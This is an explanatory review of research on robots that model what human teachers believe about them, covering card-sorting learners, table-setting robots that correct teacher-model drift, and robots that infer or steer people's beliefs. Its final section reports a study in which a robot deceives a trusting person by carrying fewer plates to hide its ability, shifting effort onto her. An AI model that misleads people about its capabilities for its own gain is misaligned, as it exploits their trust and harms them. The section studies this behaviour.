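In an online survey, 50 people could tell from such questions which features the robot was unsure about. In a later experiment, ten people taught an arm to stack dishes and could stop whenever they thought it was ready. The arm had usually learned their preferences after two to four questions. People stopped after about six questions when the arm used the combined criterion. When it chose questions only for information gain, the same people answered all twelve and never judged it ready.

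This robot models what the person believes about it, but it infers her belief only from its own questions. It can't tell from her actions that she has misunderstood, so it is open-loop in Brooks and Szafir's sense. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that people often teach better and trust a robot more when it communicates its learning, but describes the gap between what robots learn and what people think they have learned as an unsolved problem.

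### A rule instead of weights

Callaghan and colleagues' learner has to identify a discrete sorting rule, not a set of weights. Each card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape, each with three possible values. A rule sorts by one of these four properties, assigning one of its values to bin 1 and another to bin 2. Cards with the third value can go in either bin. For example, red cards might belong in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2, while green cards can go in either. There are 4 × 3 × 2, or 24, such rules, so the learner can keep a probability for each one and needs neither gradient steps nor sampling.

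The teacher places a card, the learner makes a remark, and they continue until she believes that it knows the rule. Suppose she is teaching the colour rule and starts by placing three red striped diamonds in bin 1. This eliminates every rule that would have sent the card to bin 2, leaving 16. How much the learner gains from a second card depends on which one she picks:

| Second card | Bin | Rules left |
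|---|---|---|
| Three red striped ovals | 1 | 14 |
| One red solid oval | 1 | 10 |
| Three blue striped diamonds | 2 | 9 |
| One green solid oval | 1 | 8 |

A second card can leave as few as eight possible rules, but only if it is green. A teacher who thinks of her rule as being about red and blue could easily overlook the green cards.

### Beliefs about a teacher who has beliefs about the learner

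The learner tracks what the teacher thinks using an interactive POMDP, a model described in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005). In an ordinary POMDP, an agent keeps a probability for each possible state of the world. In an interactive POMDP, it keeps one for each combination of a state and a model of the other agent, and that model can include the other agent's beliefs.

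Their example is a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Players A and B listen for growls, and each hears the correct side 85 per cent of the time. Neither knows anything at the start, and A knows this about B. They both listen, and A hears a growl on the left. A can't tell what B heard, so A's belief covers four combinations:

| | B thinks left is likelier | B thinks right is likelier |
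|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left | 72% | 13% |
| Tiger on the right | 2% | 13% |

The growl has made A 85 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left and nearly 75 per cent sure that B thinks so too.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the nesting of beliefs at a fixed level, where the simplest agent treats everyone else as noise. Planning still takes a lot of computation, because an agent that considers M models at every level must solve on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs to plan at level l, each of which is hard to solve.

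Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP*, proposed using this model for robots with human teachers. They predicted that a robot planning this way would learn to interrupt. If the teacher kept explaining something the robot already understood, it would tell her so and say what it was still unsure about. They did not test the prediction, and they expected computation to remain a major problem.

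Callaghan and colleagues avoid most of that computation by leaving out the planning. Their learner keeps a probability for each pair of a rule and a teacher model m, where m includes what the teacher thinks the learner believes about the rule. After each card it updates

new b(rule, m) ∝ P(card | rule, m) × old b(rule, m)

The learner also updates the beliefs inside each m, based on what that kind of teacher would think the learner had learned from the card. It uses a simple score to decide what to say.

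### Two biases as altered observation functions

The teacher models differ in their observation functions, which give the probability of each observation in each state. An unbiased teacher knows how much a card or a remark reveals. Callaghan and colleagues add models of teachers who misjudge this because of one of two biases.

People using the representativeness heuristic judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles their picture of it. A teacher whose picture of the rule is "red in bin 1" may think any red card is good evidence for it. The learner models this by making the probability of a card depend partly on how closely the card's features resemble the rule's, measured by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. This teacher overestimates what the learner gains from red and blue cards and neglects the cards that would rule out the alternatives.

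Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for whatever fits one's existing beliefs. The learner models this bias with the same weighting, but applies it to how the teacher interprets its remarks. A teacher of the colour rule expects to hear about red and blue, so she may give little weight to a remark about diamonds, even if that is what the learner is unsure about.

The learner detects a bias by comparing the teacher's cards with the ones each model predicts. If she follows the three red striped diamonds with three red striped ovals, the models that rely on similarity gain probability and the unbiased model loses some. In simulations, the learner eventually gave a probability of 0.99 to the correct model of a biased teacher and 0.9 to the correct model of an unbiased one.

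Real teachers may not behave like any of the models. In their 2025 proposal, Callaghan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some people ignore a learner's feedback and work through the cards systematically. A teacher who changes one feature at a time would also play the three red ovals, and the learner would take this as a sign of bias, even though she might know exactly what it had learned so far.

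### Confidence statements and understanding statements

The proposal described a three-pile version of the game and reported no results. It dealt with a simpler source of confusion. A learner that says red cards belong in pile 1 sounds certain, although it may not yet know whether the pile is for red cards or for diamonds. The proposed learner therefore starts each remark with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if", depending on how probable it considers the claim. In the 2026 study, this became the confidence statement. The learner picks a part of the rule about which an answer would be especially informative and says how sure it is of that part. Like the robot that Merker and colleagues built, it only needs to consult its own uncertainty.

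The 2026 study added understanding statements, which depend on the teacher's beliefs as well. Let p be the learner's own probability for some part of the rule, such as the class being shape, and let q be the probability that the teacher thinks it has. For each part, the learner calculates

score = p × average of [q × |p − q|]

where the average runs over the teacher models, each counted according to its probability. If the score passes a threshold, which Callaghan and colleagues set by experiment, the learner makes an understanding statement about that part and adds a confidence statement.

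Suppose the learner is 90 per cent sure that the class is shape. If the teacher thinks it is 45 per cent sure, the score is 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.45, or 0.18. If she thinks it is 80 per cent sure, the score is only 0.07, so the learner doesn't correct this small error. The score is also 0.07 if she thinks it is 10 per cent sure, even though that error is eight times as large. Because the formula multiplies the gap by q, the learner is unlikely to correct a teacher who thinks it has almost ruled out the right answer. This may seldom matter in the card game, because a teacher who thinks the learner has no idea would assume it gives each of the four classes 25 per cent, which produces a score of 0.15.

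One simulated teacher, whose model included both kinds of bias, taught that diamonds belong in bin 1 and ovals in bin 2. The learner began by saying that it was unsure if the class was colour. At the fifth step it told her, "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape", and added that it could still be colour. Two steps later it repeated the statement but said that the class could still be fill. She could tell from this that the learner had understood her point about shape, and which alternative she still had to rule out. A learner that made no understanding statements said "I think the Class is Shape" both times, which gave her neither piece of information.

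The learner can also misjudge which rule the teacher is teaching. With an unbiased simulated teacher of the same rule, it said at the fifth step that she seemed to want squiggles in bin 1, when she was teaching diamonds. It also mentioned diamonds as the other possibility, so a real teacher could have corrected it with her next card.

The learners in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* use ordered pairs of demonstrations in place of sentences.

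### Thirty teachers and three learners

Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people to teach three virtual learners each, in an order balanced across participants. They analysed data from 30, excluding three who had not understood the task and two whose software failed. Teachers earned a one-dollar bonus if they ended a session as soon as the learner knew the rule, and the bonus shrank with each further card.

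All three learners normally made one confidence statement after each card. They differed in when they said more, and in what they added:

- The ToM-2 learner paired an understanding statement with a confidence statement whenever it detected a mistaken belief.
- The ToM-0 learner made two confidence statements whenever the ToM-2 model would have made its pair.
- The ToM-0 Random learner made two confidence statements at random times.

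The extra confidence statements keep the comparison fair, since a learner that says more might get better cards for that reason alone.

The researchers scored each card by dividing its information gain by that of the best card available at that point. In the earlier example, if all the remaining rules are equally probable, the green card provides 1 bit and the three red ovals provide 0.19 bits, so the ovals would score 0.19.

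Cards that followed two-statement feedback differed significantly between the learners (F(2,58) = 7.888, p < 0.0009), and so did cards that followed a single statement (F(2,58) = 7.163, p < 0.002). The pairwise comparisons separate the effect of the learner's timing from the effect of what it said:

| Comparison | Feedback before the card | Difference between the learners | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
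| ToM-2 and ToM-0 | Two statements | Content | ToM-2 better, p < 0.0025 |
| ToM-2 and ToM-0 Random | Two statements | Content and timing | ToM-2 better, p < 0.003 |
| ToM-0 and ToM-0 Random | One statement | Timing | ToM-0 better, p < 0.025 |
| ToM-2 and ToM-0 Random | One statement | Timing, and what the teacher heard earlier | ToM-2 better, p < 0.0006 |

The comparison between ToM-2 and ToM-0 after two statements provides the strongest evidence. Both learners used the same rule to decide when to say more, and both made two statements, so the understanding statement itself very probably improved the next card. However, despite its name, the ToM-0 learner still relied on second-order theory of mind, because it used the second-order model to decide when to say more. The comparison therefore shows what understanding statements add once a learner has such a model, but not how much better the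 complete system is than an ordinary learner that makes one confidence statement every time. The study did not include such a learner.

The evidence that timing matters is weaker. Callaghan and colleagues conclude from the single-statement results that adapting the feedback at the right moments helps. But the ToM-2 and ToM-0 learners made a single statement exactly when the teacher's cards gave no sign of a mistaken belief, so those teachers were probably choosing good cards already. The Random learner made its single statements to well-informed and confused teachers alike, so the cards that followed would be worse on average even if timing had no effect.

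For the two-statement analysis, the researchers dropped the Random learner's first two rounds. The other learners needed a few cards to detect a problem, so they first made two statements at about the third round on average. The Random learner could make two statements from the start, when many cards are informative and even a careless choice scores well. Dropping those rounds is reasonable because keeping them would have inflated the Random learner's score. The decision doesn't affect the comparison between ToM-2 and ToM-0.

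None of the learners made understanding statements at random times, or about the part of the rule it considered most probable. A learner that did either would need no model of the teacher. If it elicited equally good cards, the benefit would come from the wording, which acknowledges the teacher's point before raising a doubt, rather than from an estimate of what she believes.

### Better cards but not shorter sessions

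Participants rated the ToM-2 learner's feedback as more useful, at 3.62 on average compared with 3.14 for each of the other learners (p < 0.005 in both comparisons). They did not find the feedback more relevant or the teaching more pleasant, and they were no more confident that the learner was learning or that they understood what it knew. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that people taught this learner better without realizing it.

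The better cards did not clearly save time. Session length, teachers' thinking time per card, and the number of cards placed after the learner knew the rule did not differ significantly between learners. Teachers placed somewhat fewer cards in total with the ToM-2 learner than with the ToM-0 learner (p < 0.044), but the test across all three learners missed significance (p < 0.082). The results for premature attempts to end the session were weaker still. With this many measures, a single pairwise result at p < 0.044 is only weak evidence.

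The task may have been too easy for the understanding statements to save much teaching. A perfect teacher of the colour rule can finish in four cards. After the green card in the example, she could place two red empty squiggles in bin 1, leaving only two possible rules, and then place any green card in bin 2. The ToM-2 learner made its first understanding statement at about the third round on average, when an efficient teacher would be nearly done. Participants' comments also suggest that the learners were hard to tell apart, and that the ease of teaching depended more on whether people had worked out a good strategy than on which learner they taught. Callaghan and colleagues propose testing the method on more complex tasks.

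The improvement in the card game is notable because better-informed commanders in the scout game did not clearly teach better. The cards have 81 possible combinations of features, while the commander had only eight possible combinations of answers, so a card teacher has far more ways to use what she knows about the learner. An understanding statement also identifies an alternative that she can rule out with her next card, whereas the scouts' explanations left the commander to work out what to do about their priorities.

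## A table-setting learner whose teachers take turns

Callaghan and colleagues traced a teacher's mistaken beliefs about the learner to her own biases. But a teacher who reasons perfectly can be just as wrong if somebody else taught the learner while she was away. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni give the example of a household robot that learns to set the table over a week. One family member teaches it on Monday where the cutlery goes, and another corrects the position of the mug on Thursday. When the first one returns, she teaches the mug's position again because she doesn't know the robot has already learned it.

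Mirenzi and Admoni call any gap between what the robot believes and what a teacher thinks it believes *teacher-model drift*. Their robot repairs the gap with understanding statements, which it makes in pictures instead of sentences. It shows the teacher two arrangements of the table and marks the one it has learned to prefer. The teachers give their lessons in the same format.

### Three beliefs to keep apart

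The robot's value function is again linear, with unknown weights θ. Each lesson is an ordered pair, a better arrangement and a worse one, which tells the robot that

θ · [f(better) − f(worse)] ≥ 0

This splits the possible weights in two, and the robot's particle filter makes those that contradict the lesson less probable.

Three beliefs are involved:

- **The robot's belief** about θ. Every lesson from every teacher changes it.
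- **The teacher's model** of the robot's belief. It changes only with her own lessons and with the statements the robot makes to her. She uses it to choose her next pair.
- **The robot's model of the teacher's model.** The robot can't see what she thinks, so it reconstructs her model by applying the same lessons and statements.

In the simulations, the robot's reconstruction matches the teacher's model exactly because both follow the same rule. A human teacher may forget a lesson or misread a statement. The robot would not detect this, because it is open-loop in Brooks and Szafir's sense and never checks its reconstruction against the pairs the teacher chooses.

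### What a lesson is worth in bits

Suppose the robot only has to learn which side of the plate the cup goes on. It has one weight for distance to the right and one for distance behind the plate, so θ points in the direction the cup should go. Right is 0°, behind is 90° and left is 180°. The robot already knows the cup doesn't go in front, and it considers every direction from 0° to 180° equally likely. The correct direction is 40°.

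The value of a lesson depends on the share of the possibilities that it leaves:

bits = −log₂(share left)

A lesson that rules out half of the remaining possibilities provides 1 bit, and one that rules out three quarters provides 2. Bits add up, so the two lessons together provide 3 bits and leave an eighth of the possibilities.

If the robot asks whether the cup is better 10 centimetres to the right of the plate or 10 centimetres to the left, either answer leaves 90° of the 180°, and the robot gains exactly 1 bit. It could also ask about right and behind. The answer "right" would leave only the directions from 0° to 45°, which is worth 2 bits, but the robot expects that answer with a probability of only one quarter. The answer "behind" would leave 135° and is worth 0.415 bits. On average the question brings

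0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.81 bits

No question with two possible answers can bring more than 1 bit on average, however cleverly the robot picks it. The limit also applies to the information-gain rule of Bıyık and colleagues. (A question with four options could bring up to 2 bits.)

A teacher who knows that the cup belongs at 40° also knows that the answer to the second question is "right", so she can show the robot that pair and be certain of giving it 2 bits. She can exceed the limit because she knows the answer when she chooses the pair, and the robot doesn't. She can always rule out at least half of the possibilities by drawing the dividing line through the correct direction. That direction then lies on the edge of both sides, so she can keep whichever side is smaller.

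A teacher who knows the answer can need far fewer examples than a learner that picks its own questions. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner that has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. If the learner picks its own questions, it can halve the interval each time and needs about ten. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples, one just below it and one just above, and would still need only two if the learner had to be a thousand times more precise.

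Removing possibilities is not quite the same as getting closer to the truth, though. Mirenzi and Admoni measure the robot's progress by its alignment: the cosine of the angle between a possible θ and the true one, averaged over the robot's belief. A robot that is certain and correct scores 1. They show that

gain in alignment = (2^bits − 1) × aim

where the aim is the robot's alignment before the lesson minus the average alignment of the possibilities that the lesson removes. In the cup example, alignment starts at 0.41. The robot's question about right and left has an aim of 0.49, and the answer raises alignment to 0.90. The teacher's pair is worth an extra bit but has an aim of only 0.17, because many of the directions it removes were fairly good ones, and alignment ends at 0.93. The simulated teachers choose their pairs by bits alone, so they may not always pick the lesson that helps most.

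### The drift ledger

Now suppose the robot has two teachers, Ana and Ben. Both know where the cup belongs, and both know that the robot is still considering all 180°. While Ben is away, Ana teaches that the cup is better to the right than behind. The robot's belief shrinks to 45°, but Ben's model of it stays at 180°. His drift in bits is

drift = log₂(size of the region in Ben's model / size of the region in the robot's belief)

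which is log₂(180/45), or 2. Mirenzi and Admoni work out how each kind of event changes this number, assuming that every lesson completely rules out whatever contradicts it:

1. **A lesson that Ben misses** adds all of its bits. Ana's pair raises his drift from 0 to 2.
2. **Ben's own lesson** adds the bits that the robot gains and subtracts the bits that he thinks it gains. To Ben, the right-or-behind pair still looks as if it is worth 2 bits, so he teaches it again. The robot gains nothing, and his drift falls to 0.
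3. **An understanding statement** subtracts the bits that it removes from Ben's model. If the robot shows him the right-or-behind pair before he starts, his drift also falls to 0.

| | Robot's belief | Ben's model of it | Ben's drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Ana's lesson | 180° | 180° | 0 bits |
| After Ana's lesson | 45° | 180° | 2 bits |
| If Ben then repeats her lesson | 45° | 45° | 0 bits |
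| If the robot makes a statement instead | 45° | 45° | 0 bits |

With the statement, Ben can use his turn to teach something new instead of repeating Ana's lesson. He could rule out everything below 36°, for instance, which would leave 9° of the 45° and provide 2.3 bits of information.

A useful lesson can also increase the drift. Suppose Ben, still unaware of Ana's lesson, ruled out everything below 22.5°. The robot's belief would halve, a gain of 1 bit, but his model of that belief would shrink only from 180° to 157.5°, a gain of 0.19 bits. His drift would rise from 2 to 2.81.

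Mirenzi and Admoni prove that a lesson always delivers at least the number of bits the teacher expects minus the teacher's drift. Ben's repeated lesson was the worst case, since he expected 2 bits, had a drift of 2 and delivered nothing. With more teachers, this bound soon becomes uninformative. If three others had each taught 2 bits in Ben's absence, his drift would be 6, and the theorem would guarantee only that a lesson he expected to deliver 2 bits delivers at least −4. Mirenzi and Admoni therefore use the result to argue that drift can reduce the number of bits a lesson delivers, not to predict by how much.

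### Two ways to choose a statement

The robot's simplest option is to tell Ben what it believes on average, which Mirenzi and Admoni call the mean statement. After Ana's lesson, the robot's average direction is 22.5°, so it shows him that it prefers a cup placed in that direction to one placed in the opposite direction. This rules out only directions above 112.5°, which are more than 90° from the average. The range of directions in Ben's model shrinks from 180° to 112.5°, which recovers 0.68 of the 2 bits. He would still think the right-or-behind pair was his best lesson and waste his turn on it.

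The second-order (ToM-2) statement depends on what Ben already thinks. The robot picks the statement that fits its own belief and removes the most from its model of Ben's model of the robot. Here that is the right-or-behind pair, which removes all 2 bits of drift. As long as lessons rule possibilities out completely, removing the most from Ben's model is the same as removing the most drift.

The difference matters most when the teacher already has a fairly precise idea of the robot's belief. If Ben had thought that only the 90° from right to behind remained, his drift would have been 1 bit. None of those directions is more than 90° from the robot's average, so the mean statement would have given him no information, while the second-order statement would have removed the whole bit of drift. If the teacher's model is up to date, there is no drift for either kind of statement to remove.

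With more than two weights, a mean statement can also mislead. The rule doesn't require it to fit everything the robot still considers possible. If the robot's belief has an irregular shape, some of the possibilities may lie more than 90° from the average. A teacher who took the statement literally would rule these out and conclude that the robot knew more than it did.

### Four simulated teachers

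In the simulations, four teachers took turns of two rounds each, and the robot had between 10 and 30 weights to learn. The robot made one statement at the start of each turn. Each teacher modeled the robot's belief using only the robot's statements and that teacher's own lessons. For comparison, Mirenzi and Admoni simulated ideal teachers, whose models always matched the robot's belief, and a robot that chose its own questions. They ran 50 trials and counted the rounds until the robot's alignment reached 0.8.

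| Who chose the pairs | Rounds per weight | Rounds for 20 weights |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | 1.6 | 32 |
| Teachers without statements | 1.1 | 22 |
| Teachers with second-order statements | 0.95 | 19 |
| Ideal teachers | 0.8 | 16 |

Teachers who knew the answer but not what the others had taught needed about a third fewer rounds than the robot did when it asked its own questions. Drift added 0.3 rounds per weight compared with ideal teachers, and second-order statements removed half of that increase. They could hardly have removed all of it, since each teacher missed six lessons between turns and received only one statement to make up for them. Mean statements helped with 10 weights, but with 20 or more they were no better than silence and sometimes worse, possibly because some of them misled the teachers in the way just described.

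The table leaves out the time the statements take. With one statement for every two lessons, second-order statements save time only if a teacher can understand each one in at most about a third of the time a lesson takes. That seems likely when a lesson means building two arrangements by hand, but less likely when it takes a single click.

For every kind of teacher, the number of rounds grew in proportion to the number of weights. Mirenzi and Admoni prove that the number of bits a robot needs must grow at least this fast, but the minimum they derive is far below what the robot used. For 30 weights and an alignment of 0.8, the minimum is fewer than 7 bits, whereas the robot took about 48 rounds when it asked its own questions, with each round providing up to 1 bit.

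The ledger does not hold exactly in these simulations. Under its assumptions, one mistaken lesson would rule out the truth for good, so the simulated robot only lowers the probability of whatever a lesson contradicts. As a result, the regions have no sharp edges, and their sizes can't give the drift in bits. Mirenzi and Admoni instead measured drift by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved needed to turn the teacher's model into the robot's belief. By this measure, drift jumped whenever a new teacher took over. Mean statements kept it within bounds, and second-order statements reduced it steadily, as we would expect from the ledger.

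The simulated teachers also had advantages that people lack. They calculated the best pair from thousands of particles, could use any pair, even one that was impossible on a real table, and absorbed every statement perfectly. Their only disadvantage was out-of-date information about the learner, which may be one of the milder problems a teacher can have. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (2020) examines teachers who plan lessons using a faulty model of the learner, and concludes that estimating the learner's initial knowledge well matters much less than estimating its learning rate well.

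### A hidden co-teacher and 101 people

For the human study, Mirenzi and Admoni asked people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each object has three features: its distance to the right of the plate, its distance behind the plate, and minus the sum of the squares of those distances. Each feature has its own weight for each object, which makes nine weights. The squared term lets a linear value function represent a best position. Without it, moving an object further to the right would either always be better or always be worse. For example, if the weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.01 and distances are in centimetres, the best place for an object is 20 centimetres to the right of the plate and 10 behind it.

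Participants saw a picture of the correct arrangement and taught the robot by dragging objects into a better and a worse arrangement. In each block of 16 rounds, they alternated with a simulated co-teacher every two rounds, and the co-teacher went first. During the co-teacher's lessons, participants saw only a screen stating that the robot had learned something in the meantime. The co-teacher always had access to the robot's exact beliefs.

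Each participant taught one block without statements, one with mean statements and one with second-order statements, in a balanced order. In the blocks with statements, the robot made one before each of the eight rounds, so participants received statements more often than the simulated teachers had. They put each statement into their own words by completing "The robot believes ...", or answered that they weren't sure. The most informative comparison is between the two kinds of statement. They looked the same and came with the same instructions, so any benefit of simply pausing to think about the robot should be equal in both.

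Mirenzi and Admoni excluded 5 of the 106 people who finished, because they had taken more than 100 minutes. They compared the robot's alignment at the end of each block and how much participants had reduced regret in their own eight rounds. Regret is the value lost when the robot arranges the table by the weights it has learned instead of the true ones. The effect size d is the average difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of that difference across participants.

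| Second-order statements compared with | Final alignment | Regret removed by the participant |
|---|---|---|
| No statements | d = 0.30, p = 0.006 | d = 0.24, p = 0.038 |
| Mean statements | d = 0.24, p = 0.018 | d = 0.07, p = 0.476 |

Mirenzi and Admoni acknowledge that these effects are small. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.30 means that about 62 per cent of people got a better result with second-order statements than with none, compared with 50 per cent by chance, and a d of 0.07 means 53 per cent did. d measures the average gain relative to how much the gain varied between people, so it can't be used to tell how much better the robot set the table.

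The evidence that second-order statements beat mean statements therefore comes from final alignment, and the co-teacher gave half of the lessons that produced it. Perhaps participants who received second-order statements chose lessons that left the co-teacher more useful things to teach. Regret may also be too coarse to show small improvements, since robots with somewhat different weights can put the cup in nearly the same place. Or the true difference may be small, and only one of the two measures happened to detect it. Comparing how much alignment rose during participants' own rounds would help decide between these explanations. For now, I consider the advantage over silence reasonably well supported and the advantage over mean statements tentative.

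The study leaves open whether the robot learns better from pairs people choose than from its own questions, although that expected advantage was the reason for letting people choose. Participants also completed two blocks in which the robot asked the questions, but the published analysis omits them. The 50 per cent reduction in rounds comes from simulated teachers who made no mistakes.

### Whether teachers absorb what the robot shows them

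When the robot chooses a second-order statement, it assumes the teacher took in all the earlier ones. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* (Chen, Palacci and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to expect people to use this kind of information. In its two online experiments with 312 adults, teachers adjusted their examples to feedback from learners. Learners also gave more feedback when the examples didn't suit what they already knew, much as the table-setting robot picks statements to correct a teacher's outdated beliefs about it.

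But a person who sees that the robot prefers one arrangement to another still has to work out what this implies about nine weights, and people do this in different ways. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, used examples to teach people how a robot behaves, and grouped the people by learning style. Those whose reasoning resembled inverse reinforcement learning were best at predicting what the robot would do next. The table-setting robot in effect assumes that every teacher reasons this way.

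A robot could test the assumption instead of relying on it. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) built a delivery robot that teaches people its own reward weights. For example, if it takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, an observer can infer that mud is at least twice as bad as a step. The robot tracks the person's belief with a particle filter, but it also asks her to predict its route in new situations. When she gets one wrong, it corrects its model of her and gives her another demonstration. This reduced the regret in people's test answers by 43 per cent compared with a baseline method. In the table-setting study, participants restated each statement and rated after each turn how much the robot had learned about each object. That study's robot could have used these answers to check its model of the person,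 but it did not.

Teachers can also make the opposite of Ben's mistake and believe that the learner has ruled out more than it has. In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) asked 20 people to choose examples that would show a newcomer how to switch on a machine that worked only with two particular blocks on top. The teachers rated their confidence at 6.05 out of 7 on average, but only half of the 200 learners made no more than one mistake when they then predicted what the machine would do. The examples were good enough for someone who considered only simple combinations of blocks, but real learners considered many other rules, such as that the blocks had to spell a word or stand a certain distance apart. Without feedback, the simulated teachers in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* also overestimated their learners.

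The ledger does not cover this mistake, because it assumes that the teacher's model still includes everything the robot considers possible. Mirenzi and Admoni note that a biased teacher could break that assumption and that their method would need extending. The method's statements couldn't correct the mistake either. Suppose the robot still considers 90° possible but Ben thinks only 45° remain. A pair of arrangements can rule out directions in his model, but it can't restore any. The card-sorting learner could restore directions in words, because it followed each understanding statement with a doubt.

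## Predicting and steering what a person believes about a robot

Brooks and Szafir infer what a person believes about a robot from how she acts, whereas the table-setting robot never checked its model of a teacher's beliefs against what she did. Suppose someone has to walk past a robot arm packing a box. She will pass close to the arm if she expects it to stay over the box, and keep farther away if she thinks it might swing round. Her path is evidence of what she believes about the robot, even if the robot has no information about what she believed when she came in.

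### Reading a belief from a path

Write m for the person's model of the robot, which gives the probability she assigns to each of its possible moves r in a situation s. She plans with that model, so the value she sees in an action a is an average over the moves she expects:

Q(s, m, a) = Σ P(r | s, m) × [reward now + γ × value of the next situation]

The Boltzmann choice model and Bayes' rule then give a belief about m, just as they do for θ:

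P(m | path) ∝ P(m) × Π P(a | s, m)

Suppose passing close is worth 1 more to her than keeping clear if the arm stays put, and 1 less if it might swing. If β is 1 and both models start out equally likely, one step that keeps clear raises the probability that she expects a swing to 73 per cent. A second such step raises it to 88 per cent.

Brooks and Szafir tested the method online with 102 people, who moved a marker across a grid, past a virtual robot, to one of three goals. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed spot or chased the participant. Participants were told which of these to expect, practised and had to pass a quiz, so the researchers knew what each person believed. They used 10 participants to set the reward function and tested the method on the other 92. From a single crossing, it identified the right model of the robot 45.2 per cent of the time, compared with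 25 per cent by chance, and ranked the right one first or second 78.5 per cent of the time.

Most errors were confusions between the stationary robot and the one heading for a fixed spot, or between the random robot and the chasing one. People can safely pass close to either robot in the first pair, but not to those in the second. The paths therefore mainly showed whether people thought the robot was safe to pass, which may be all the information a robot needs to decide how much room to leave.

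Brooks and Szafir also expected that allowing for m would help them infer which goal a person was heading for, but in this task the second-order model performed almost the same as one that assumed she saw the robot as a fixed obstacle. Every participant had an accurate belief about the robot that stayed the same throughout a crossing, so the experiment did not include people who were mistaken or still learning, whom a robot would have most reason to help.

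### Fitting how the belief changes

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, allow the belief to change. Someone who steers an unfamiliar robot arm may not know that it lags in one direction, but she learns from watching it move. Here m is her estimate of the arm's physical behaviour, and it follows a learning rule L:

new m = L(starting m, everything she has seen and done so far)

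Nobody knows what L is for real people, so Tian and colleagues estimate it with a neural network. Their data contain the arm's movements and the person's commands, but not m. They assume that each command is roughly the best one according to her current m, and look for the network and the starting m that make the recorded commands most probable. In general this takes too much computation, because the algorithm would have to work out a new plan for her every time m changes. They therefore approximate the arm's motion as linear and her costs as quadratic, which gives a formula for her best command and lets them fit the network by gradient steps.

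The robot then plans with m as part of the state of the world, alongside the arm's position. When its job is to teach, its reward is

−|m − true physics|² − |executed motion − her command|²

so it gains by correcting her but loses by overriding her.

A robot can help a person learn about it faster by exaggerating its behaviour. Suppose its arm drifts 15 millimetres to the left on each stroke, she expects no drift, and each stroke moves her estimate a fifth of the way to what she sees. After three strokes she expects a drift of 7.3 millimetres. If the robot doubles the visible drift to 30, she expects 14.6 after three strokes, and the robot can stop exaggerating. But if she actually learns twice as fast, she will expect 23.5 millimetres after the exaggerated strokes, which is further from the truth than the 11.8 she would have reached without help. The robot therefore needs a good estimate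 of how she learns as well as what she currently believes.

In simulations, a robot that had fitted L to 50 demonstrations taught about as well as one that knew the true learning rule. It usually stopped intervening once the simulated person understood the robot. The exception was a simulated person who operated a robot arm and ignored small errors. A small misunderstanding always remained, so the robot kept intervening.

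In the real experiment, 12 people provided data on how they learned to steer an arm, and another 10 tested the teaching robot. They pointed a finger at a webcam to guide the arm around four targets, while software added a drift. Their commands were closer to the ideal ones when the robot taught them than when it did not (F(1,19) = 12.943, p < 0.01). But they did not feel that they controlled or understood the arm better. Tian and colleagues suggest that runs of about a minute were too short for people to notice the difference.

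People may also have been reacting to the robot without learning much. When an arm pulls further to the left, its operator steers harder to the right, which can bring her command closer to the ideal one even if her beliefs haven't changed. A final run without the robot's interventions would have separated learning from reacting, but the experiment didn't include one.

Tian and colleagues also simulated people whose goals could change. In one task, a person wanted to put an object in one of three trays and didn't notice that only one had room. The robot was rewarded for finishing the task with little intervention, not for persuading her. A robot that accounted for changes in her goal still pushed hard towards the empty tray early on, until she wanted that tray too. When the robot assumed her goal was fixed, it worked against her for a while and then gave in.

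### When a robot gains from a false belief

The robots in those simulations tried to bring people closer to what the designers considered correct. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, consider a robot whose interests differ from the person's. The two set a table over two rounds, and in each round one of them can bring up to two plates. Both benefit from having more plates on the table, but each does better if the other carries them. At the end, each earns 1 for every plate on the table. For each round, each also loses the square of the number of plates they carried, multiplied by 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person.

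| | Robot carries | Person carries | Plates on the table | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows the robot's cost | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Person trusts the robot | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |

In this model, a trusting person assumes that the robot acts as if she already knew its costs, so she doesn't expect it to try to influence her. A robot that acted this way would earn 1 for bringing a second plate but incur three times its effort cost, so it would leave the plate behind only if that cost were above one third. When she sees the robot bring only one plate, she concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings the next two herself. The robot gains 0.4 by hiding what it can do, and she loses 2.

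A more suspicious person realises that a robot with a cost as low as one seventh might also bring a single plate to mislead her. If she was already fairly sure that carrying was easy for the robot, one plate does not change her mind, and the robot does best by carrying all four. A trusting person with the same initial belief is still fooled. But a suspicious person who starts with very little idea of the robot's cost ends up carrying the plates, even though she allows for deception.

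Influence can also help the person. In a simulation, a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal, and the person at first greatly underestimated how heavily the robot weighed its own effort. The robot began by pulling the table the wrong way, which convinced her to take over, and both did better over the whole task. When the simulated person did not learn from the robot's actions, the pull could just waste effort.

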